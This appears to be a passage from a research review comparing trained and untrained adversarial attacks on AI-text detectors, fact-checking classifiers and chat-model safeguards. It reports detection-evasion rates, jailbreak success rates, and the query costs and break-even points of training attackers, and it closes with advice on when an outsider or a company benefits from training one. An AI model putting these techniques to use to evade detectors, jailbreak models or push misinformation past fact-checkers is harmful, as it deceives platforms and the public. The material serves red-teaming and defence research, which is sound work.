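Guided paraphrasing cut detection by an average of 88% relative to the original rate, compared with about 30% for simple paraphrasing. Excluding the detector used to guide the paraphrasing lowers the average only to 86%, so nearly all of the effect transferred to other detectors. Guided paraphrasing even worked on RADAR, a detector trained to resist paraphrasing. GPT-4o rated the quality of the guided paraphrases at 4.48 out of 5 on average and the simple ones at 4.75.

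Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all learn to model human writing in roughly the same way, so text that passes as human with one detector also passes with the others. The trained Llama 2 model's evasion transferred unevenly between detectors, which is evidence against this. However, Nicks and colleagues had given their statistical detectors an advantage by letting them use Llama 2 to calculate probabilities. In practice, someone running a detector usually doesn't know which model wrote a text.

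The search could need up to 15,000 scores for a 300-token paraphrase. These scores come from a detector the attacker can run privately, and the real target receives only the finished text.

### The same model prompted, searched and trained

*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. It compares three attackers built from the same model, Qwen3-4B. The first was only prompted to paraphrase. The second wrote four paraphrases and used the one that a RoBERTa detector scored as most human, provided it was similar enough to the original. The third was trained by reinforcement learning on scores from RoBERTa and Fast-DetectGPT, then wrote one paraphrase per text without querying any detector.

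| | Original text | Prompted | Best of four | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected by RoBERTa | 20.3% | 11.1% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Detected by Fast-DetectGPT | 38.8% | 14.8% | 9.2% | 0.2% |
| Detected by Binoculars | 36.7% | 15.8% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Detected by MAGE | 84.3% | 72.0% | 66.6% | 8.9% |
| Average detection | 45.0% | 28.4% | 21.7% | 2.4% |
| Quality, 1 to 5 | – | 3.78 | 3.77 | 2.51 |
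| Meaning score, 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.32 |

The trained attacker was far better than the others at evading all four detectors, including Binoculars and MAGE, which were not used to train it. But the quality of its text was much worse. The meaning score, which measures whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other, fell from 0.97 to 0.32. This suggests that many paraphrases no longer meant the same thing as the original. The reward made this likely because it weighted similarity only a tenth as much as evasion.

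A smaller test suggests that much of the advantage depends on this loss of quality. While choosing their settings, Ranganath and Ramesh tested a version trained with the same reward weights on 1,000 machine texts. Its quality score was 4.10, and the three detectors other than MAGE caught 5.0% of its texts on average. In the full test, the same detectors caught 6.7% of the untrained attacker's best-of-four texts. Ranganath and Ramesh warn against comparing the two tests directly, and it's unclear why quality fell so much between them. Still, when the trained attacker wrote well, it may have been only slightly better at evading detection than an untrained one with four tries.

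Choosing among four complete paraphrases is also a far weaker search than the one Cheng and colleagues used, which chose every token. The study therefore shows that training evades detection better than a weak search does, but not that it would outperform a strong one.

A detector that flagged text for being too unpredictable, as well as too predictable, might also catch many of the trained attacker's texts. Their perplexity was 149, compared with 27 for the original texts. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.055 on them, meaning it almost always scored them as more human than real human writing.

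### Tuning on human writing instead

StealthRL's success against two unfamiliar research detectors didn't carry over to commercial ones. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, tested its released model on GPTZero and Pangram and found that it didn't usefully combine evasion with preserved meaning. Simple paraphrasing also failed, while DIPPER partly worked.

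When Llama 3 8B with only general pretraining continued a human-written sentence, GPTZero gave its text a 96.7% probability of being human-written, and Pangram gave it 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. The most successful attacker in the tests was based on this observation. These detectors seem to respond largely to habits that models pick up in instruction tuning.

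Xu and colleagues started with the model that had only general pretraining and tuned it as little as possible to paraphrase. They had GPT-5-nano paraphrase 11,757 human passages, then trained the model to turn each paraphrase back into the human original. At test time, the model rewrites a text up to ten times, and each round makes the text look more human but moves it further from the original.

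The researchers designed this tuning to evade detectors, but it isn't attack training because it uses neither adversarial examples nor detector responses. This suggests that an attacker can need some kind of tuning without needing to learn from the model it attacks.

Automatic scoring also missed a changed date in one published example. In the original news story, London's police were criticised in 2016 for using photographs of knife-crime victims. By the tenth round, the date had become November 2018, yet GPT-5-nano gave the text 9 out of 10 for preserving meaning.

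Training can also give an attacker's text a style that a detector can learn to recognise. *MASH* (2026) describes a trained attack on detectors and a defence against it, which retrains a detector on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts rewritten by the attack. Retraining cut the attack's success to almost zero in most subject areas, though the detector became less accurate on unaltered texts.

### Red-team testing and the loss of variety

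Red-team testing means looking for inputs that make a chat model respond badly, so that its developers can fix the problem. These inputs are usually new questions or requests rather than altered texts, so there may be no original label to preserve. Variety matters more, because a thousand versions of one question may all expose the same fault.

In an early study, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and a classifier to check the replies for offensive content. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Their methods of writing questions ranged from prompting a model without examples to reinforcement learning, and differed in how varied and difficult the questions were.

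Reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety because it usually maximizes average reward, which doesn't increase when the model finds a second kind of successful question. Suppose a model at first generates two kinds of question equally often, and one gets a bad reply 90% of the time and the other 80%. The even split gets a bad reply 85% of the time, but generating only the first kind would raise that to 90%, so training pushes the model to drop the second kind.

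A penalty for drifting from the original model reduces this problem. With a reward equal to the success rate and a penalty weight of 0.05, the best possible attacker would ask the first kind of question 88% of the time and the second kind 12%. Another remedy is to give extra reward for questions unlike earlier ones.

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) change the objective itself. They train a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward,

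$$P(x) \propto R(x),$$

so in the example it would ask the two kinds 53% and 47% of the time. Its overall success rate would be about 85%, so the extra variety would cost five points.

In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train a small red-team model. After supervised training on collected examples, 8% of the inputs it generated succeeded. Further training with a GFlowNet, followed by training on its own successful inputs, raised this to 79%. The average similarity between inputs fell from 0.62 to 0.54, so they also became more varied. The loss of variety therefore comes from the usual objective rather than from attack training in general.

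The 8% came from a model already trained on example attacks, so it isn't an untrained baseline. The result shows that learning from a victim's responses added a great deal to imitation, but not how well the same model would have done with a good prompt and no attack training. A safety classifier also judged whether attacks succeeded, which leaves room for reward hacking.

More varied attacks may also transfer better to other models. When Ozcam and colleagues tested their trained attackers on a larger version of the target model, the English inputs kept their high success rate, but the success rate of the Turkish inputs, which were less varied, fell sharply. Other differences between the two languages could explain this result.

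### A prompted attacker and a tuned one

*Jailbreak Mimicry* (Ntais, 2025) compares prompting and fine-tuning an attacker model to get past chat models' safeguards. It reports a success rate of 12% for the prompted attacker and 81% for the fine-tuned one on the same 200 test items.

However, the prompted attacker was Llama 3 8B and the tuned one was Mistral 7B, so the 69-point gap combines the effect of tuning with any difference between the models. Llama 3's low score may also partly reflect refusals caused by its safety training rather than a lack of ability.

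The tuned attacker's score is based on one attempt per item. If each try had an independent 12% chance of success, the prompted attacker would reach 81% in 13 tries, though it would probably need more in practice.

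## What training costs and when it pays back

An attacker trains a model once, before the first attack, but has to repeat a search for every text. Training can therefore take more effort than it saves on ten texts but still be worthwhile for a million. The number of texts needed to justify training depends on which resources matter to the attacker.

### What there is to pay for

Papers mostly measure the resources an attack uses by counting queries to the victim model. That count matters a great deal when the victim is someone else's online service, but hardly at all when the attacker has a private copy. An attacker with a copy mainly needs computing time. For example, each of Roth and colleagues' training runs took about 4 to 64 hours on one graphics processor.

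Attackers who prompt a commercial language model also pay a fee for every text, such as the 1.5 to 7 cents per input in the Deceptor attacks, which they would avoid by running a small trained model on their own machine.

Supervised training uses data instead of queries. CT-GAT needed no victim model during training, and afterwards it averaged between 6 and 93 queries per text. But it learned from 1.5 million successful attacks that another team had already collected, and few tasks have a dataset like that.

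The risk of being blocked is different because it can end the attack. In the fact-checking test described below, the trained attacker XARELLO averaged about 7 queries per text, and the untrained BERT-ATTACK about 147. Suppose a service has a 1% chance of blocking the attacker at each query. The chance of getting through $q$ queries is then $0.99^q$, which is 93% for 7 queries and 23% for 147. However, training on the real service would take far more queries than either attack.

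### The break-even point

Suppose an untrained attacker uses $q_0$ queries per text and succeeds on a share $s_0$ of texts. It then uses $q_0/s_0$ queries per success, because the failures cost queries too. A trained attacker uses $q_1/s_1$. If training takes $T$ queries, then $N$ successes cost

$$N\,\frac{q_0}{s_0} \ \text{ without training, and } \ T + N\,\frac{q_1}{s_1} \ \text{ with it.}$$

The two are equal at

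$$N^* = \frac{T}{q_0/s_0 - q_1/s_1}.$$

If the trained attacker doesn't use fewer queries per success, the fraction's denominator is zero or negative, and training never yields a net saving in queries.

In Roth and colleagues' experiments on financial news, the untrained and trained paraphrasers each generated 48 rewrites per text with beam search decoding. The untrained one succeeded on 11.3% of texts and the trained one on 88.1%. Counting each rewrite as one query, that is about 425 queries per success (48/0.113) without training and about 54 (48/0.881) with it, or about 370 fewer.

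The paper gives no total for the training queries, but its appendix allows an estimate. There were 1,370 training texts and 167 validation texts, so each pass through the data (an epoch) took roughly:

- 1,370 queries for the single rewrite of each training text that the model learns from
- 65,760 queries for the 48 candidates per training text that update the reward baseline
- 8,016 queries for the 48 candidates per validation text

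That is about 75,000 queries per epoch, or 15 million over the maximum of 200 epochs. Dividing by 370 gives a break-even point of about 40,600 successes. Training could stop earlier if the validation results got worse, but the paper doesn't give the number of epochs completed. If a run stopped after 20, the break-even point would be about 4,100 successes. Roth and colleagues also trained each attacker three times and kept the best, which triples the number of training queries.

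Most of these queries are used to compute the baseline. With 4 candidates per training text instead of 48, 200 epochs would take about 3 million queries, and the attack would save that many after roughly 8,000 successes. But the baseline is meant to make training less erratic, and the results already varied a lot between runs.

The break-even point also depends on which untrained method the attacker would otherwise use. The table compares the trained paraphraser with four such methods from the same paper, assuming 15 million training queries.

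| Untrained alternative | Success rate | Queries per success | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser, beam search decoding | 11.3% | 425 | 41,000 successes |
| Paraphraser, best decoding method | 21.4% | 224 | 89,000 successes |
| Masked model, light search | 60.4% | 126 | 211,000 successes |
| Masked model, heavy search | 91.2% | 1,459 | 11,000 successes |

The light search is the hardest to beat because it uses so few resources. Someone who wants many adversarial texts, and doesn't mind which originals they come from, should probably use it instead of training. Someone who needs to get nearly every text past the classifier has to compare training with the heavy search. Training recovers the resources spent on it about 20 times sooner in that comparison than against the light search. The formula can't be used to make this choice because it gives every success the same value.

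It also counts all 48 rewrites for the paraphrasers, although an attacker could stop at the first success. Stopping there would reduce the trained paraphraser's queries to perhaps 10 per success, but would hardly change how many queries training saves, because most of the untrained paraphraser's queries go to texts where it never succeeds.

Roth and colleagues ran small public classifiers themselves, so their queries used only computing time. If a service charged a tenth of a cent per query (again an invented figure), 15 million queries would cost $15,000.

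### Learning one classifier's weaknesses

*Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents XARELLO, which is designed to imitate an organisation that spreads misinformation and repeatedly attacks the same classifier. BERT generates 20 possible replacements for each token in the text. A neural network then estimates the value $Q(s, a)$ of making replacement $a$ in text $s$, counting both the immediate reward and the reward that later replacements could add.

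In the adaptation phase, the attacker tries replacements on the victim and earns a reward $r$ for each. The reward is 1 if the text fools the victim, and otherwise equals the shift in the victim's confidence towards the wrong label. Training moves the estimate closer to

$$r + 0.5 \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the text after the replacement and $a'$ is any possible next replacement. In the attack phase, the weights stay fixed and the attacker simply makes the replacement with the highest estimate. From then on, it needs only the victim's label, to know when to stop.

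Adaptation lasted 20 epochs. In each epoch, the attacker made five attempts at every text, with up to five replacements per attempt, so each text took 5 to 25 queries. Fact-checking used 3,200 training texts and 400 more for monitoring progress, for a total of 360,000 to 1.8 million queries. Adaptation took 18 to 42 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the task and victim.

The table shows results against a BERT classifier. The numbers in brackets are queries per success, calculated by dividing the reported average number of queries by the success rate.

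| Task | XARELLO, not adapted | XARELLO, adapted | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 76.9% (117) | 96.2% (31) | 69.7% (115) |
| Fact-checking | 86.2% (86) | 99.5% (7) | 77.0% (191) |
| Rumours | 33.3% (2,293) | 43.6% (1,449) | 43.9% (1,764) |
| Hyperpartisan news | 56.0% (1,071) | 58.3% (968) | 96.5% (672) |

BERT-ATTACK is a fairer benchmark than XARELLO without adaptation, which has no good way of choosing replacements. On fact-checking, adapted XARELLO used about 183 fewer queries per success than BERT-ATTACK, so it would save as many queries as adaptation used after 2,000 to 9,800 successes.

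On news articles, training XARELLO would never save as many queries as it uses. A long article fills all 512 token positions that XARELLO can handle, which gives more than 10,000 possible replacements at each step. During adaptation, five replacements seldom fooled the victim, so the attacker had few successes to learn from. Adaptation can still work on long texts. Against an LSTM, a weaker victim, it raised the success rate on rumours from 53.7% to 97.3% and cut the average number of queries from 618 to 84.

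Some of these savings make the text less readable. Przybyła and colleagues read 67 of the successful propaganda texts and found that XARELLO relied heavily on replacing pieces of words. It turned "hypocritically" into "hypoclipically", which a hurried reader might miss, but also turned "from the american people" into "from the my us".

### When the victim changes

Training an attacker reduces the total number of queries only if it saves more queries than it used before the victim's owner changes the model. Someone who gets 20 claims a day past the fact-checking classifier would need between 98 and 492 days to save as many queries as XARELLO used for adaptation. Przybyła and colleagues didn't test an adapted attacker on an updated victim.

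An update may not erase everything the attacker has learned. The closest evidence comes from *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making*, in which Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used REINFORCE to train an attacker called SDM-ATTACK. Its model learns which word to change next, and the program then tries synonyms for that word on the victim. They trained the attacker on one dataset and used it on others, each with its own BERT classifier. The table gives the success rates.

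| Classifier attacked | No training (random weights) | Trained on AG News | Trained on short film reviews | Trained on IMDB | Trained on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.9% | 62.4% | 81.8% | 82.9% | 87.6% |
| IMDB | 56.1% | 59.2% | 88.2% | 89.3% | 85.8% |
| Short film reviews | 27.8% | 29.9% | 66.5% | 51.4% | 40.5% |
| AG News | 38.3% | 53.2% | 39.6% | 43.4% | 43.6% |

On the IMDB classifier, attackers trained on either of the other review datasets did almost as well as the one trained on IMDB itself. The attacker trained on news did little better than random. A routine update to a classifier probably changes less than switching from Yelp to IMDB does, so an attacker could often keep working after an update with little or no further training.

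This is less likely if the owner trains the new version on the attacker's texts. When Fang and colleagues did that, SDM-ATTACK's success rate fell from 91.4% to 79.2% on IMDB and from 77.9% to 50.6% on AG News.

### Hours of training, seconds per text

Training SDM-ATTACK used 2,500 texts per dataset and took 2 to 16 hours, depending on the length of the texts. Fang and colleagues call this negligible for anyone attacking large batches. *TF-Attack* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides timings that help check that claim. It compares SDM-ATTACK with three attacks that involve no attack training, using IMDB reviews to attack BERT and a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA.

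| Attack | Attack training | Seconds per review, BERT | Seconds per review, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | No | 32 | 1,034 |
| BERT-ATTACK | No | 29 | 1,126 |
| SDM-ATTACK | Yes | 21 | 983 |
| TF-ATTACK | No | 14 | 123 |

When attacking BERT, SDM-ATTACK took 8 seconds less per review than BERT-ATTACK. If training took 16 hours, which is plausible because IMDB has the longest texts, SDM-ATTACK would make up that time after 7,200 reviews. If training took 2 hours, it would need 900 reviews. These figures are rough because the training times and attack times come from different papers and perhaps different machines.

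TF-ATTACK was faster still, so training SDM-ATTACK would never save time compared with using TF-ATTACK. TF-ATTACK uses ChatGPT to sort the words into five levels of importance, instead of querying the victim about every word. It can then replace all the words in one level at once. The call to ChatGPT costs money, but a slow victim has to run far fewer times.

By these timings, TF-ATTACK was nine times as fast as BERT-ATTACK against LLaMA, but another test in the same paper suggests about four times, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. Li and colleagues also say that SDM-ATTACK's reinforcement learning is hard to use on large victims because it takes so many iterations. Training takes longest on slow victims, which are also where a faster attack would save the most time.

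### Is a yes-or-no victim too expensive to learn from?

*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier account of the attack on fact-checkers that uses two copies of GPT-4o. It argues that reinforcement learning is badly suited to attacking systems that return only "true" or "false", because a near miss gets the same response as a hopeless attempt. The attacker can't learn anything until it succeeds by chance, and the resulting updates are noisy. According to the paper, training can take hundreds of thousands of iterations, each requiring a query that a commercial service may limit or charge for. A large language model can already reword a claim in many ways, so it can start with plausible attempts.

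Their own results show how rare the rewards would be. Without revised instructions, GPT-4o fooled Perplexity on roughly 1.6% of tries, so a model learning from those responses would see one success in about 60 queries. Even measuring a success rate $p$ that low, with a standard error of a tenth of its value, takes

$$\frac{1-p}{0.1^2\,p} \approx 6{,}000$$

queries. With 500 claims and ten queries each, the whole experiment on Perplexity allowed at most 5,000.

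Limits on posting make the problem worse. Przybyła and colleagues think social media sites allow at most 100 posts a day. At that rate, one account would need almost ten years to make 360,000 queries, the lowest estimate for adapting XARELLO to fact-checking.

An attacker can instead train on a surrogate that returns confidence values, as Chen and colleagues did when they trained RL-ATTACK on a safety classifier before using it on chat models. The rewards are then no longer sparse, and training requires no queries to the real victim. If the owner has released the filter, the attacker can train on an exact copy.

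An attacker trained on a surrogate can also save victim queries even if it is much less effective on the real victim. With the same number of candidates per text, it only has to succeed more often there than the untrained attacker. In the financial-news example, its success rate could fall from 88.1% to 22% and still be slightly higher than the untrained paraphraser's best result.

But the surrogate has to resemble the victim in relevant ways. In the CAMOUFLAGE tests, texts that older attacks made using a surrogate classifier fooled the three modern fact-checkers at most 3.9% of the time. Those tests used finished texts rather than a trained attacker, but an attacker trained against a classifier that judges only a claim's wording could hardly learn how to disrupt a web search.

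A fact-checker with its own web search would be a better surrogate, but it wouldn't be free. CAMOUFLAGE built two of its victims from published methods, using Google's search service and a large language model. An attacker could do the same, but every training query would require at least one search and one call to the model.

### Who should train an attacker

| Condition | Favours search without training | Favours training |
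|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | A few hundred | Many thousands, on similar subjects |
| Stability of the victim | Frequent or unpredictable updates | Few updates, or updates that leave old weaknesses in place |
| Feedback during the attack | Confidence values | Labels only, if a surrogate or copy gives confidence values for training |
| Queries allowed per text | Hundreds | About ten |

These conditions often conflict. An outsider attacking a commercial service has the most to gain from a trained attacker that needs only a few queries, but usually can't train against it. Unless the outsider has a convincing surrogate for the service, prompting a large language model is probably the better choice, even at 30 to 50 cents per claim. A convincing surrogate makes training attractive for a long campaign.

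A company testing its own classifier can query it without limit, so it can either train an attacker or run a heavy search on every text. For an occasional test of a few hundred texts, the search is simpler and avoids training runs that might fail. Training makes more sense if the company wants tens of thousands of adversarial texts against a classifier that stays the same. If it retrains the classifier on those texts, it may have to train the attacker again before the next round.
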